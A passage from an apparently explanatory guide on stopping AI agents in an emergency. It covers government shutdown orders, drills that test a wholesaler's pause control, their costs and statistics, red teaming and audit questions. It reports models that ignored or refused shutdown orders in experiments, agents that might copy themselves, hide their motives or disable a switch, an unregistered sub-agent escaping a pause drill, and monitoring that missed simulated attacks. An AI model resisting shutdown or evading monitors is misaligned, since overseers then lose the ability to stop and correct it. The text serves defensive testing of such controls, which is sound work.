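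Another objection is that an official could use the switch to punish a company for political reasons, or could make a mistake. The order to Anthropic shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a decision when the evidence is secret. The House bill provides more protection than Anthropic had, because the Secretary would have to make a specific finding, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sought review. But one official would still decide, and the model could be offline for seven days before the Secretary had to answer a petition. California's proposal would let a developer go straight to court to have the order suspended.

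The last objection is that the switch might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a model may copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. This is a strong reason to stop agents at several points, but it applies equally to a switch that only the company controls. A government order has a further weakness because it works through the company and so cannot reach copies that others run outside the country.

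The dispute is partly about two separate things, a duty to build a working stop and the power to order one. The duty gives officials no power over a company, and it helps whoever later decides to use the stop. The objections about disruption and abuse mostly concern the power to order a stop. They are stronger the longer an order lasts, so limiting its length would address them better than withholding the power.

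Suppose a thousand firms like the wholesaler depend on one model, and each hour of a shutdown costs them $50 million in total. A needless shutdown would cost about $23 billion if it lasted 19 days and $3.6 billion if it lasted three. If acting on a genuine alarm would prevent $100 billion in damage, the formula H / (H + D) gives a threshold of about 19% for the longer shutdown and 3.5% for the shorter one. An official who can order only a three-day shutdown can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

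A law could let the Secretary act alone for three days and require the Secretary of Commerce and a judge to approve any extension. The first decision would be as fast as under the present bill, but a politically motivated official would need two other people's approval to prolong the shutdown. An order that lapses should leave the model under restrictions, as the wholesaler's expired pause does, so that a judge's delay doesn't return a dangerous model to full use.

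### Preparing for an official order

An official order won't carry the signatures of the wholesaler's keyholders, so the firm needs a separate procedure for it. The designer should ask a lawyer which authorities in each country can stop the firm's agents, and record each authority's phone number from an official source. Because an attacker could forge an order to halt the agents, a keyholder who receives an order should call the authority at that number before acting. If the order is genuine, one keyholder should be able to carry it out without a vote, because a firm given 90 minutes' notice could miss the deadline while waiting for a quorum.

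The agents should not restart just because a legal order ends. The authority may have withdrawn the order because it lacked jurisdiction or a court found an error in the paperwork, and neither reason shows that the agents are safe. The wholesaler should treat the withdrawal as permission to begin its own restart procedure. It can use the shorter delay for false alarms if the auditor confirms that the agents never had a fault.

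Official orders to the model provider can also affect the wholesaler. Its contract with the provider should require the provider to pass on any such order at once, and to say which services will stop and what would allow them to resume. This won't always be possible, because an order may be secret.

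## Test the control before relying on it

The wholesaler has chosen its keyholders, channels and restart rules, but it has not yet used them to stop an agent. Its staff may be too confident that they can. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by the software vendor WanAware in which about 90% of IT leaders were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, but only 26% expected to know the agents' effects within minutes. The law may not require a firm to find out whether its controls work. Perez notes that the EU AI Act requires firms to notify one another and the authorities about a dangerous system, but these duties don't require anyone to confirm that it has stopped running.

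*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary US guidance, advises companies that train or test advanced agents to run drills and to attack their own controls before using them. In experiments, some models have ignored or refused orders to stop, and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models obeyed in every scenario. The test must therefore work even if the agents do not cooperate and even if they know it is a test. The tester should measure what the bank, the model provider and the suppliers receive rather than rely on the agents' reports.

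### Six measures and four tests

The wholesaler can use the same six measures throughout:

- alarm to quorum: the time from the monitor's first call to the last approval that the order needs
- quorum to halt: the time from that approval until the last agent can no longer act
- share halted: the agents and sub-agents that stopped, divided by all those running when the order arrived
- late actions: orders, payments and other effects completed after the order
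- time to safe state: the time from the order until staff have met all four conditions for a safe state
- needless stops: sound agents that the pause halted, and harmless alarms that led to a pause.

The last measure guards against a control that scores well by stopping everything. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) deals with the same problem in KillBench, a benchmark for text that halts malicious web agents when they read it. A text that halted every agent would get a perfect score for stopping but make legitimate agents useless, so the benchmark also tests each text on 250 harmless tasks.

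Each of the four tests below is more realistic and more disruptive to run than the last, so the wholesaler should fix any problems found in one test before starting the next.

| Test | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Keyholders talk through an emergency in a meeting | Estimates of the three times and of late actions; needless stops in harmless scenarios |
| Component test | A program sends orders to one enforcement point at a time | Quorum to halt, share halted, late actions and needless stops at that point |
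| Unannounced live drill | Keyholders pause 30 working agents at a time they did not expect | All six measures, for a tenth of the agents |
| Full pause and staged restart | Keyholders pause all 300 agents and bring them back in stages | All six measures, and the faults that each restart stage reveals |

A desk exercise can be short. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. The wholesaler should include one alarm that turns out to be harmless, to see whether the keyholders pause at every alarm. The exercise can reveal that two people each expected the other to phone the bank, but it can't show whether either would wake up at 02:10.

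In the component test, the wholesaler replaces an agent with a simple program that ignores every instruction to stop and keeps sending requests. The payment service passes only if it refuses those requests. The tester should also send pause and restart orders that the service must reject, such as a pause order with the same signature twice or a restart order signed with pause keys.

Stopping an agent may trigger new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Staff have to disable that task before they stop the agent, so the tester should plant a harmless one and see whether they find it. Lu also recommends an independent verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The verifier can be simple, because checking whether a process is still running is much easier than doing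 the agent's work. It should run after the halt to avoid delaying the shutdown.

A live drill also tests the control when keyholders are asleep and agents are working. TechTarget recommends regular drills on agents in production that measure response times and confirm that the agents have lost their credentials. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests giving an agent several harmless changes to make, withdrawing its permission halfway through, and independently checking its queued actions and delegated tasks. Homeland Security News Wire calls such a test on a whole group of agents a "stand-down drill".

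The keyholders should treat every alarm as real until the tester ends the drill. They also need a code word that means "this is not a drill", in case a real emergency begins during one. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In at least one drill a year, therefore, no keyholder should answer, so the monitors have to pause the agents by themselves.

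The best time for the first full pause is before launch, when idle agents cost nothing. After launch, the staged restart alone would cost about $480,000 in idle time on a normal day, though it might cost a tenth of that on a public holiday with few deliveries. The tester should plant a known fault, such as a wrong price for one product, and record the stage at which it appears. The tester should also leave an old order in the queue to check whether the restart releases orders that staff should have deleted.

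### A drill on 30 agents

An outside tester who is not a keyholder runs this drill. The 30 agents buy packaging and have their own price feed, so the keyholders have good reason to pause only these agents. The false prices apply only to goods from a dummy supplier that the tester controls. The outgoing queue holds every order for ten minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The tester puts false prices in the feed, and the agents begin to order far too much |
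| 03:04 | The price monitor rings all five keyholders |
| 03:07 | The operator on duty orders a one-hour pause of the 30 agents |
| 03:08 | The queue, the payment service and the model provider refuse the agents' requests; the firm's dashboard shows every agent halted |
| 03:12 | The tester sees new orders reaching the dummy supplier |
| 03:19 | The security lead approves a longer pause, which completes the quorum of two; the head of finance has not answered |
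| 03:26 | Staff trace the orders to a sub-agent and cancel its login |
| 03:30 | The bank completes a $10 payment that an agent sent at 03:06 |
| 03:45 | Staff finish the list of open transactions, and the agents are in a safe state |
| 04:08 | The other four keyholders approve the restart, the auditor confirms that the agents had no fault, and the two-hour delay begins |
| 06:08 | The agents resume work |

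The first approval took 3 minutes and the quorum took 15. The known agents stopped one minute after the operator's order, but the last sub-agent took 19 minutes. Of the 30 agents and their 20 sub-agents, 49 (98%) stopped on time. Six orders and one payment went through after the pause order, and the agents reached a safe state after 38 minutes. None of the other 270 agents stopped. The three idle hours cost $15,000.

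The head of finance had changed phones two weeks earlier, and nobody had registered the new one. The monitor's regular signal was supposed to reveal a broken connection, but the only warning was an alarm on the phone itself, and the old phone was in a drawer. The phones should reply to the signal so that the monitor can detect a missing reply. The absence did not threaten the quorum of two, but the restart needed all four remaining keyholders, so one more absence would have blocked it.

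A parent agent had started the missed sub-agent without registering it and had given it a login to the supplier's website, so its orders bypassed the queue. The sub-agent reached the model through another department's account, and the enforcement points accepted its requests because they refused only those from a list of known agents. They should accept requests only from registered agents, and suppliers should accept orders only from the queue. If 2% of the firm's agents escaped a pause in a real emergency, they could still waste about $40,000 an hour. Until the register is complete, the keyholders should choose a wider pause than they otherwise would, even though, as Lu warns, incomplete records may cause a shutdown to interrupt unrelated work.

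The payment went through because the firm held orders for ten minutes but sent payments straight to the bank. Holding payments equally long would have caught it, and few suppliers would notice the delay. A faster vote would have made little difference, since the payment left before anyone answered the phone.

Without the tester's own supplier account, the firm would probably have recorded a perfect drill, because its dashboard showed every agent halted at 03:08.

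### How often to repeat the drill

Phones, logins and software change, so a control that works today may be broken in six months without anyone noticing. Suppose a hidden fault that would block a pause appears once every two years on average, and that a drill always finds it. Longer gaps between drills leave such a fault in place longer. The table assumes, as before, one emergency every ten years and a loss of $10 million if the pause fails.

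| Interval between drills | Time with a broken control | Expected loss a year | Cost of drills a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | $213,000 | $15,000 | $228,000 |
| Three months | 6% | $60,000 | $60,000 | **$120,000** |
| One month | 2% | $21,000 | $180,000 | $201,000 |

For short intervals, the control is broken for about λT/2 of the time, where λ is the number of new faults a year and T is the interval in years. If a drill costs c, an emergency occurs e times a year and a failed pause costs F, the cheapest interval is

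T = √(2c / (λeF)).

For the wholesaler this gives 0.24 years, or about three months. The fault rate is a guess, and finding three faults in the first drill suggests it is too low, so the early drills should be closer together. Lu adds that every relevant change to the system requires a new check.

### What a run of clean drills proves

A drill that finds no fault is weaker evidence than it seems. If a pause fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the firm can't exclude with 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

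p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A control that fails 22% of the time would still pass 12 drills in a row about 5% of the time. After 12 clean drills, the true failure rate may be far lower than 22%, but the drills don't prove that it is.

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate that the firm cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one drill every three months, 12 drills take three years and 59 take almost 15. The formula also assumes that the control stays the same. If the wholesaler replaced its agents and their harness every six months, it would have at most two drills for any one version. Some older results would still be useful, such as how quickly the keyholders answer. But when staff repair part of the control after a failed drill, the count restarts for that part.

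Component tests build up evidence faster than live drills. A program can test the payment service every night, and a year of clean results would be good evidence that the service's failure rate is below 1%. Those results would provide no evidence about the keyholders' phones. The wholesaler should therefore automate tests of the machines and use its few live drills to test the people and how the parts work together.

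### Tests against an adversary

The arithmetic assumes that failures happen by chance, as when a battery goes flat. An attacker, or an agent that wants to keep running, looks for a case the drills left out, and even 59 drills without a failure don't show how often the control would fail in that case.

Perez describes an attack on a control that industry already tested against accidents. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its makers built it to reprogram the safety controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Staff discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A test of whether the controllers could stop the plant might have missed the malware until the attackers used it.

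To look for such weaknesses, the wholesaler can hire a red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since repaired. Anthropic also ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only in some trials, so a single trial of any of those 12 could have been misleading. These tests concerned monitoring, the first step of a pause. Their designers made the attacks hard to catch, so the 50% missed every time shows how much a determined attacker can hide, not how often monitoring would fail on an ordinary night.

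AI agents can take part in a red team, but NIST, NSA and CISA advise using them only where actions outside the agreed limits could not harm critical systems. The wholesaler should let the agents attack a copy of the pause system that has no connection to the bank.

A restart after a real emergency needs some of the same tests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend confirming that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before agents run again, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The wholesaler can run its component tests during the timelock so that they add no idle time.

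### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask for records and repeat some of the tests, whether the firm hires the auditor or the state assigns one as California's experts suggest. The auditor should first request a list of everything the agents can use to gain access. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises firms to list each system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegated permissions before an incident, and to work out what they can isolate without disrupting the business.

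| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which accounts, keys and delegated permissions can the agents use? | The firm's list, compared with the access that each service actually accepts |
| Does a pause also stop sub-agents, scripts and scheduled tasks? | Logs from the bank, suppliers and model provider for the hour after a drill |
| How soon can a quorum approve a pause at night? | Reply times from every unannounced call in the past year, including unanswered ones |
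| Can one person produce several approvals? | A list of who can reset each keyholder's devices and edit the list of keys |
| Do the services reject forged, repeated and expired orders? | Results of component tests that used such orders |
| Can the alarm and the order avoid every system that the agents can reach? | A drill with the firm's email, chat and main network switched off |
| Do the agents stop if no message gets through? | A test in which staff let a lease lapse |
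| Can anyone shorten the restart delay or bypass it? | A red team's attempt to do so, and the services' logs of that attempt |
| Do the restart stages reveal faults? | A record of which stage caught each planted fault |
| Can two hostile keyholders keep the agents idle? | A test pause that expired into restricted mode |
| Do honest keyholders hesitate to pause? | The written promise of protection, and reviews of alarms that nobody acted on |
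| Can staff carry out an official order in time? | A timed exercise that includes the call to confirm the order |
| Do the test results apply to the present system? | A dated list of changes to models, tools, keys and settings since each test |
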